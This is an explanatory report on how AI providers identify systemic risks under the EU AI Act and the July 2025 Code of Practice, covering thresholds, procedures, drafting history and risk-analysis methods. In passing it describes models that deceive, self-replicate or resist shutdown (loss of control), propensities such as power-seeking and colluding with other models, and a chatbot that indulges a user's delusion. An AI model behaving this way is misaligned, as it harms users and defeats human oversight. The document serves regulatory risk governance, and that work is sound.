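# How providers identify systemic risks from general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

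## What the EU AI Act requires and which models it covers

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. One chapter covers the general-purpose AI models on which companies build many of those products, and it places its heaviest duties on the developers of the most advanced models. These developers must identify the risks of large-scale harm from their models, which the Act calls "systemic risks", judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce the risks.

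The Act largely leaves open how providers should look for systemic risks. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides much of the missing detail. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office.

### General-purpose AI models

A model is the trained component inside the AI system that people use. Article 3(63) of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different downstream products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, whether as a public download or through a paid interface. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release.

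The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Providers can estimate the total for a training run fairly easily, because it grows roughly with the number of the model's parameters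 (its adjustable internal values) multiplied by the number of training examples. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for whether a model is general-purpose, so it allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the compute threshold may be general-purpose. The Commission will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

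### The threshold for systemic risk

The additional duties apply only to some general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, as it stood on 27 July 2026, they apply to a model if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

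High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)). This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it two years ago may not meet it today. Article 51(2) also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That is a hundred times the Commission's indicative figure for classifying a model as general-purpose.

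*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that duty can arise before training is complete, because developers allocate computing resources for large runs well in advance.

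Judging models by compute can also miss some that pose systemic risks. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers from the European Commission, accepts that a model behind the state of the art might pose such risks through its reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

ESM3, a protein-design model, may fall into a gap in the Act's coverage. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it because it produces proteins rather than human language and its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. They acknowledge that their rating of the seven steps is subjective, and they cite researchers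 who doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world danger. Their legal argument is stronger, although the Commission allows exceptions, which leaves some room to cover such a model.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) packs several conditions into one sentence, and each of them narrows or widens what a provider has to look for.

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A very unlikely catastrophe can therefore count as a risk, and no harm needs to have occurred yet.

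The most restrictive condition is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, a risk falls outside the definition if a much weaker model could do the same damage just as easily. Bulk spam, for example, would be excluded because models well behind the frontier can write it.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact may result either from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Those effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before listing a risk.

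Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through the companies that build on its model to their customers. A weakness in the model can reappear in every product that contains it, whereas a mistake in how one shop set up its chatbot affects only that shop.

The Act's examples of systemic risks, in Recital 110, include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, unintended problems in controlling autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. Discrimination fits awkwardly with the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, since simple models can discriminate too. A provider that reads the definition strictly will identify fewer risks than one that starts from the recital.

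The sources of systemic risk in the Code include a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A *capability* is something the model is able to do, such as find an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, such as hallucinate, which means presenting false statements as facts (CSET, 2025). An *affordance* is something its configuration and surroundings let it do, such as run commands on a computer connected to the internet. The same model can be fairly harmless in a chat window and dangerous with that kind of access, so a provider that tests only capabilities will overlook some risks.

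### The duties and their dates

Article 55(1), as summarised by CSET, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against digital and physical intrusion. The duty to assess and mitigate, in Article 55(1)(b), is the legal basis for risk identification, because a provider must find a risk before it can assess it. CSET criticises the Act for being vague about what assessment means in practice.

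All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission promised that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can now impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

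Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models subject to the systemic-risk duties. All three were already available, so the 2027 deadline applies to them.

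### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and national governments. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. Below, "the Code" means this third chapter unless the context shows otherwise.

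Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Code is one way to show compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate. Providers that don't sign must comply with the Act by other means.

The European Commission's *Article 53* text, which sets the rules for the general duties, grants a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow European harmonised standards. The presumption means that regulators will assume a company complies. CSET writes that signatories of the Code enjoy it too, but the text says that until such standards exist, providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker position. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so a signatory that searches for risks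 carelessly could still get into trouble.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI was listed separately because it had signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

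Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the Commission's AI code. A year later, Meta was still not on the list of signatories, and neither were large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. By then, the list was somewhat shorter than the original 26.

### How many providers the rules reach

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies must search for systemic risks, because the European Commission also lets providers sign the safety chapter if they neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. Several signatories are small firms.

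In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They based this on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which they read as centred on risks specific to frontier capabilities. They also warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many models that are not at the frontier. Only a handful of models exceeded it when lawmakers passed the Act, but estimates suggested that hundreds would within a few years.

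The chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria other than compute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare local firms. The Commission can change the threshold itself, and Article 51(3) requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

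The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. An internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Article 51 threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July.

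The delay matters for risk identification because the chapter's procedures were designed for a few very large companies with large research staffs. If the threshold doesn't change, smaller providers whose models are well behind the frontier will have to run the same search for risks or argue that they should be exempt. The Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms, but a firm can be too large to qualify and still have no team that studies, for example, biological weapons.

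### Where identification sits in the process

Signatories set out their approach in advance in a Safety and Security Framework, the standing description of how they manage systemic risk. For each model they then carry out a full assessment in four steps, which Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's text prescribes:

1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
2. Analyse each of them, which includes estimating its probability and severity.
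3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, put safety or security measures in place and start again from identification.

A provider must complete the full process at least once before it places a model on the market. It must repeat the process if its reasons for judging the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into products changes substantially (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It does not have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still sound.

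Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose beforehand, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or a new group of users gets access. After release, they also monitor the model and take account of serious incidents. Any of these can prompt a broader assessment or a new full one.

Signatories analyse and judge the acceptability of only the risks they identified in the first step, so a risk they miss gets no estimate and no safeguard of its own. To prevent the worst omissions, the Code requires every signatory to treat four risks as identified: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Identifying any other risk depends on the provider's own search, and outsiders will rarely be able to check how thorough it was. The results go to the AI Office in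 a Model Report, and CSET points out that signatories need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

The four steps are also not strictly sequential. Literature reviews and model tests formally belong to analysis, but they are among the most likely ways to discover an unlisted risk, so the Code lets a provider use them when it compiles its first list of candidate risks under Measure 2.1. The recitals add that identification should take into account how fast people are adopting models and where research is heading.

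## From a broad list of risks to the systemic risks of one model

Under Commitment 2 of the Code, a provider notes everything that could plausibly go wrong on a large scale with its model, examines each item and keeps those that meet the definition of a systemic risk. It also adds the four specified risks to its list, whatever this search finds. Measure 2.1 sets out both procedures, and Appendix 1 contains the categories and tests that the provider applies.

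### Compiling the candidates

Providers start their search from five types of risk, which follow the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These types overlap. For instance, a cyberattack on a hospital endangers both public health and public security.

These categories are too broad to be of much use on their own, so the final text from the European Commission adds examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. Some are physical or economic, such as major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure or the environment, and threats to economic security. Others concern people's rights and wellbeing, such as public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. The examples also include harm to democratic processes, concentration of power, non-human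 welfare, and illegal or false content, including child sexual abuse material. A provider must consider these examples, but it doesn't have to conclude that any of them is a systemic risk for its model.

The provider must take three kinds of information into account:

- **Model-independent information**, meaning research and data that are not tied to one model, such as literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts.
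- **Information about the model and similar models**, including the results of monitoring after release, serious incidents, and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.
- **Information from public bodies**, meaning anything relevant that the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or an initiative endorsed by the AI Office has published or sent to the provider. The Code's example of such an initiative is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

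A "similar model" is one that the provider assumes, from what it knows, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. Similar models matter most before release, when nobody outside the company has used the new model much and there are few or no incidents to study.

A risk becomes a candidate if it "could stem from the model and be systemic". The provider needs no evidence at this stage that the harm is likely. This low threshold is useful because later filtering, however careful, can't add a risk that was left off the list.

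### Testing whether a candidate is systemic

The provider next analyses the nature of each candidate and its possible sources. Appendix 1.2 divides the characteristics that describe a risk's nature into "essential" and "contributing" ones. The three essential characteristics come straight from the Act:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market.
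3. That impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

The six contributing characteristics describe what tends to make a risk systemic:

1. *Capability-dependent*: the risk grows as models become more capable, or may emerge only at the frontier.
2. *Reach-dependent*: it grows as more people use the model.
3. *High velocity*: it can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
4. *Compounding or cascading*: it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
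5. *Difficult or impossible to reverse*: undoing the damage would take extraordinary effort, money or time, if it is possible at all.
6. *Asymmetric impact*: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not weight these characteristics or set a minimum number of contributing ones. It states only that they "inform" identification. But the word "essential" suggests that a candidate risk must have all three characteristics taken from the Act, so a fast, irreversible and widespread risk would still be excluded if it were not specific to high-impact capabilities.

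That condition is much stricter than capability-dependence. Suppose every new generation of models makes a certain kind of fraud somewhat easier, but criminals already commit it successfully with old models. The risk is capability-dependent, but a strict assessor would say that it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, and the provider can add its own. Fourteen are capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, planning over long periods, recognising when it is being tested, and automating AI research. Ten are propensities, including discriminatory bias, "power-seeking", "colluding" with other AI models, and "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties). The remaining thirteen are affordances and features of the model's surroundings, such as its access to tools and computing power, how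 easily someone could remove its safeguards, how many people use it, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more from it.

These lists help a provider connect a general worry to a particular model. For a large-scale cyberattack, the provider might ask whether the model can find unknown software flaws, tends to disregard limits on what it may access, and can be run by users as thousands of copies at once. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the lists "pretty state-of-the-art" and had never seen better ones. The lists are strongest on what a model can do and weaker on how much each source of risk matters, because the Code does not rank the sources and many of the capabilities also make models useful.

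Finally, signatories use this analysis to decide which candidates are systemic. The Code offers no scoring method and no rule for when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under one recital, however, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the Act's definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of the harm. Another invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the science is incomplete. Both favour keeping a severe but poorly understood risk on the list, although neither would justify keeping one that plainly lacks an essential characteristic.

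### The four specified risks

The four specified risks skip this filter because the drafters had already applied the same types, characteristics and sources to them, and had considered international approaches as well. Appendix 1.4 defines each of them fairly broadly:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** cover accidents as well as attacks. A model can contribute by making weapons easier to obtain or by making them more destructive.
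- **Loss of control** means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, and models that create or improve other models autonomously.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, particularly on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

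A signatory can't remove one of these specified risks from its list by arguing that its model is harmless. It can make that argument later, when it estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must also define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For a risk it added through its own search, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

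However, CSET notes that the process ends only when every identified risk is acceptable. Each added risk therefore requires more analysis and could become another obstacle to release, so a provider that is unsure about a borderline risk has a commercial reason to leave it out.

### Scenarios and the Model Report

After settling the list, the provider follows Measure 2.2 and writes systemic risk scenarios, which describe how each risk might materialise. For cyber offence, a small criminal group might get around the model's safeguards, use the model to find a flaw in widely used software and attack several electricity companies in one night. Testers can use this scenario to decide what to look for, such as whether the model can find that kind of flaw without expert help. The provider also builds on the scenarios when it models the pathways to harm in more detail.

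Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that asks for "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the provider. A provider could comply by writing one rough scenario per risk if it could defend that as appropriate, but it would be less likely to notice other routes to the same harm.

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe in the Model Report how it searched for risks within the five types. The provider must also describe its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products, and the uncertainties in those assumptions. Finally, the report must describe and justify the systemic risks the provider found and give the results of its risk modelling.

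The measure does not expressly require providers to list the candidate risks they rejected or explain why they rejected them. This gap is important because a wrongly rejected risk is the error an outside reader would most want to catch. The AI Office can still ask about rejected risks, since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to account for them on request. But the description of the search process may be too general to show the AI Office that it should ask.

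### Why identification runs in a loop

Much of the information for the first step comes from later steps, which supply the model-independent information (Measure 3.1), the monitoring results (Measure 3.5) and the reports of serious incidents (Commitment 9). The provider therefore identifies risks, studies them and returns to its list with what it has learned.

Signatories must update the Model Report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, even when nothing else prompts a new full assessment. The few exceptions include models that have not changed and models that a more capable one will replace within a month.

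The loop works better for risks already on the list. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information "relevant to the systemic risk", and Measure 3.5 describes monitoring in similar terms. Read literally, both cover only risks the provider already has in mind. A provider that has listed cyber offence will search for news about cyber offence, but it has no comparable instruction to look for a harm that nobody there has thought of. It may still come across one through open-ended tests or user complaints. How often that happens depends on how widely the provider looks, which the Code leaves largely to the provider's judgment.

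### Two candidates in the filter

Harm to users' mental health from prolonged chatbot use and concentration of power through automated AI research both correspond to examples in Appendix 1.1, so both are candidates. Neither is one of the four specified risks, so the Code does not settle in advance whether they are systemic. The table gives one plausible assessment of each under the filter.

| Characteristic | Mental-health harm from prolonged chatbot use | Concentration of power through automated AI research |
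|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Disputable: weaker models can also hold long, intimate conversations | Probably: weaker models cannot do the research |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes, if many people use the model heavily | Very large if it happens, but some would call it speculative |
| Spreads at scale across the value chain | Yes: many products can share one model's habits | Disputable: the harm may begin inside the provider |
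| Capability-dependent | Possibly | Yes |
| Reach-dependent | Yes | Only partly |
| High velocity | Usually not | Possibly |
| Compounding or cascading | To a small extent | Yes |
| Difficult to reverse | For the people worst affected | Probably |
| Asymmetric impact | Partly: one model update can affect every user | Yes |

#### Mental health

A chatbot that someone talks to for several hours a day might agree with beliefs that are becoming delusional, or gradually replace the person's friends. With millions of users, even a small proportion of such cases would be a public health problem. Several of the Code's sources of systemic risk apply, including the ability to persuade, a tendency to produce misinformation, the number of users and the vulnerability of the people affected.

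Whether the risk stays on the list depends almost entirely on whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A strict assessor would ask whether a model well behind the frontier could do the same damage. It probably could, since a fairly simple chatbot can flatter a lonely person for hours. Much of the danger may also come from the product built around the model, such as notifications that draw users back or the lack of an age check. The strict assessor would conclude that the company running the chatbot should address the risk and that the model provider can drop it from the list.

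Another assessor might look at the degree of harm. The most advanced models may be more persuasive, keep track of longer conversations and speak in a more natural voice. If so, a problem that was minor with earlier models could become serious with these, and the serious form would arguably be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Researchers could narrow this disagreement by comparing people who use strong and weak models equally heavily, in otherwise identical products, to see whether harm rises with capability. The strict assessor would have the better case if it didn't. Even if harm did rise, the two could still disagree about how large the difference must be before the risk counts as "specific", because neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure.

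The specified risk of harmful manipulation concerns *strategic* distortion that targets large populations or important decision-makers, so it doesn't clearly cover the harm a chatbot can do to a user simply by being agreeable.

Even if a provider drops the candidate risk, Commitment 9 still requires signatories to report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10 days. Those incidents then inform the next round of risk identification. If enough of them accumulate, the provider will find it hard to defend its decision to drop the risk.

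#### Concentration of power

In the other candidate risk, a provider uses its own model to do most of the work of developing the next one. Its research speeds up, it pulls far ahead of its competitors, and a few people at the top gain economic or political power that no government can effectively check. The Code's sources of systemic risk include the ability to automate AI research, the ability to self-improve, and access to computing power.

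Here the specificity test supports keeping the risk, because a model that cannot do research cannot cause this chain of events. But the result depends on how the risk is worded. "Concentration of power" might well fail, since a company can also become dominant by owning data centres or buying its rivals. "Emotional dependence on highly persuasive, personalised models" has a better chance of passing than "harm from prolonged chatbot use". Providers word their own lists, and the Code does not tell them how finely to divide the candidate risks, so a provider can largely decide the outcome before applying the test.

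The condition that the impact must spread across the value chain is harder to apply, because the decisive use of the model might take place entirely inside the company. The risk still seems to fall within the definition, though a sceptic could disagree. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that stem from the development and use of a model as well as from its release, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. The dominance of a single supplier would also eventually affect every business that depends on its models. However, the phrase "across the value chain" fits more naturally with a flaw that passes from a model into the products built on it.

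Assessors will also differ on whether the harm is reasonably foreseeable. Someone who expects the pace of research to depend on human researchers for many years may consider the scenario too speculative to list. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should extrapolate from current research trends rather than wait for complete data, which weakens that position.

This risk differs from loss of control, in which humans can't direct a model, because it involves a small group directing the model successfully. It therefore needs different safeguards, such as outside oversight of how the company uses its best models. A provider could still object that it already covers the subject under loss of control, since that definition mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models, and the tests would be much the same. To list the risk, a provider must name itself as a possible source of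 the danger, which is a lot to expect when the search is voluntary.

### How the drafts changed the list

Both candidates depend on the provider's judgment because the drafters shortened the compulsory list and made the filter stricter. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) required signatories to treat six risks as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Under that draft, signatories "may" also identify others, such as major accidents or large-scale invasions of privacy.

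That draft had no real test for whether a further risk was systemic. Its list of characteristics mainly described risks, for example by whether the harm was intentional, sudden or hidden. The drafters asked for suggestions on what the criteria should be and on how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed an answer a month later. It listed considerations based on the Act's definition, including specificity to high-impact capabilities, and others, such as speed and irreversibility, that remain in the final text. It also listed three practical considerations: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess parts of it.

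Appendix 1.2 of the final Code leaves out those practical considerations. Their removal makes it harder for providers to set aside new and poorly understood risks. Under the December wording, a provider could have set aside concentration of power partly because there was no established way to measure it. The final text still refers to recognition in international approaches, but only as a reason for choosing the four specified risks.

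The compulsory list had five entries in December. Automated AI research, previously a separate risk, became part of "loss of human oversight". The drafters kept discrimination but limited it to illegal discrimination on a large scale that results from a model's propensities, and excluded intentional misuse. They also narrowed the entry on manipulation, dropping loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", which it had covered in November.

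In the same draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists might eventually belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. The lists stayed in the Code, so only signatories have formally committed to treating the four specified risks as identified. Other providers must work from the Act's definition.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, referred to "selecting" systemic risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". It moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one. The final text, published in July, kept discrimination off the compulsory list, which now has four entries.

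By contrast, the Code came to rely much more on providers to search for risks beyond the compulsory list. The first draft, in November 2024, left signatories free to identify further risks. The December draft committed them to considering some, and the final Code of July 2025 committed them to a structured search with prescribed risk types, information and tests.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

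The change in how the third draft treated discrimination drew the sharpest criticism. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, called it a "downgrading" of fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in the drafting, also objected, warning that the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act and from the protection of fundamental rights.

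CDT's main legal argument is that the drafters apply two tests where one should be enough. A model has to be advanced enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules, and then each risk has to arise specifically from the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT would replace the second test with one based on the scale of the impact, because a widely used model can spread an old problem such as discrimination through thousands of products. It points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, that Recital 110 gives discrimination and privacy as examples, and that under the Act risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

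This argument is only partly convincing. Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can affect, but it separately requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters did not invent that condition, and reach alone can't satisfy it. The recital's examples are better evidence for CDT, since they suggest that lawmakers did not intend a reading strict enough to exclude discrimination altogether.

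CDT also tried to show that discrimination could meet the narrow test. It cited research on African American English which found that larger language models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This shows that a form of discrimination can increase with scale, which makes it capability-dependent, and that bias will not necessarily disappear as models improve. It does not show that only the most advanced models discriminate in this way, so a strict assessor could still exclude the risk.

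The organisation's practical case is stronger. According to CDT, the third draft justified the change by saying that other parts of the Act and other EU laws would deal better with the optional risks. CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- The Act's rules for AI systems may not apply to a product just because it contains an advanced model. Where the rules for high-risk systems do apply, they cover only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which may exclude a bias that comes from the model.
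- The General Data Protection Regulation covers privacy, but regulators decide case by case whether a model falls within its scope.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

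A company building a recruitment tool, for example, might have to check it for bias without knowing what the model's provider had found, because the draft did not require providers to pass on their measures for detecting bias. External assessors were also required to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, so no one had to check whether the provider had wrongly left out discrimination.

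One argument for a short list is that companies have limited resources, and each additional compulsory risk requires staff, tests and documentation that might otherwise be devoted to preventing a catastrophe. The other is that the wording of the Act centres on frontier capabilities, which is also how the experts who led the drafting read it.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, goes further and proposes limiting the list to risks that a provider can assess by studying the model alone. It would also have removed harmful manipulation from the compulsory risks, arguing that manipulation depends heavily on how a company designs and deploys a product and that Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative AI systems.

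The point about measurement has some merit, since a tester can more easily check whether a model finds a software flaw than whether it would change a million people's opinions. But a risk that is hard to measure still exists, and the ban in Article 5 doesn't require developers to find out how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, criticised the priorities for a different reason. Its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft warned that spending heavily on the listed categories would leave too little for risks with better evidence behind them, and it was still dissatisfied with the selection in the third draft. This criticism weakens the argument from limited resources, because having limited resources is a reason to choose carefully but does not by itself show that the most extreme risks should come first.

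The final text is a compromise. Discrimination and privacy did not return to the compulsory list, but they are now among the examples that signatories must draw on when identifying risks, as is the environment, which CDT had said was missing altogether from the third draft. The listed sources of risk include discriminatory bias, disregard for fundamental rights, and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of those rights. Harmful manipulation stayed compulsory despite the industry-friendly objections, and its definition now refers to exploitation based on protected characteristics.

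The rights groups' gains are mostly procedural. A signatory has to consider discrimination and describe its search to the AI Office, but it may still conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and take no further steps. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter have asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. If the Commission did so, providers could exclude most forms of discrimination with little fear of challenge.

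## Structured risk analysis inside the company

A provider's staff can do much of the search for candidate risks before anyone tests the model. Commitment 2 of the Code requires "a structured process" and Measure 3.3 requires "state-of-the-art" risk modelling, but the Code does not specify which methods qualify. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final text has less detail on risk assessment frameworks than the drafts and relies more on general principles. Providers can borrow methods from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers have spent decades working out how things might go wrong.

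### Working forward and working backward

An analyst can start from something the model can do and ask who would use that ability, for what purpose and on what scale. Suppose a new model remembers months of conversation with each user. Two candidate risks are that a lonely person might come to depend on the chatbot and that a fraudster might use it to keep up false romances with hundreds of people at once.

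Engineers draw this kind of reasoning as an event tree, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as a map of the possible outcomes of a single initiating event. The event might be a user telling a chatbot about a delusional belief. The analyst adds a branch wherever something could prevent harm. Here, the branches could be whether the model recognises the problem, whether it challenges the belief, whether the product suggests a break, and whether a friend steps in. These four yes-or-no questions give up to 2^4 = 16 paths, and the analyst follows each to its end. Some will be paths nobody had considered, such as one where the model recognises the delusion but goes along with it because the product's instructions reward long conversations.

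A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts with a harm, the "top event", and asks what would have to happen first. Causes that must occur together are joined by "and", and causes that are each enough on their own are joined by "or". For a long regional blackout, something must disable the grid's control software *and* the operators must fail to restore it quickly. Three things could disable the software:

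- Criminals use a model to find a flaw in it.
- Criminals use a model to trick an engineer into revealing a password.
- A coding agent at a software supplier introduces a serious fault by accident.

This tree has three minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the blackout. The last one involves no attacker, so a team that searched only under "cyber offence" would probably have missed it.

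Fishbone diagrams are a simpler version of the same idea. The harm is the head of the fish, and each rib is a category of causes, such as the model, its data, its users or the company's own staff. The diagram doesn't show which causes must combine to produce the harm, but a team can draw one in an hour, and an empty rib marks a category the team hasn't examined.

Analysts can miss risks in either direction. Working forward requires knowing what the model can do, which may not be clear until after training, and working backward requires someone to have already identified the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that nuclear engineers therefore combine the two approaches.

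SaferAI, a French non-profit, has done much of the work of adapting these techniques to AI. Its paper *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends that developers take risks from the literature and from open-ended testing and turn each into a detailed scenario with separate, measurable steps. SaferAI's later paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), says this chain of steps should contain an initiating event, the conditions that must hold, human mistakes and system failures along the way, the success or failure of each safeguard, and the final harm. Writing out every step forces the analyst to notice those that a sentence such as "criminals misuse the model" would leave out.

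*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also describes a 2025 approach that starts from both capabilities and harms. The approach adds "propagation operators", which describe how a risk can grow as small effects accumulate, as adversaries exploit it or as it spreads through society. These are useful under the AI Act because a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale, which an ordinary fault tree does not naturally represent. The paper still calls risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

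### Scenario workshops

In a scenario workshop, a company brings together people with different expertise, such as engineers, security staff, product managers and perhaps a biologist. A common exercise is to imagine that the model has caused a disaster a year after release and to explain how it happened. Participants often write down their ideas separately first, so that the most senior person doesn't set the direction. The group then picks the most plausible or most severe scenarios and works out the steps that would lead to each one.

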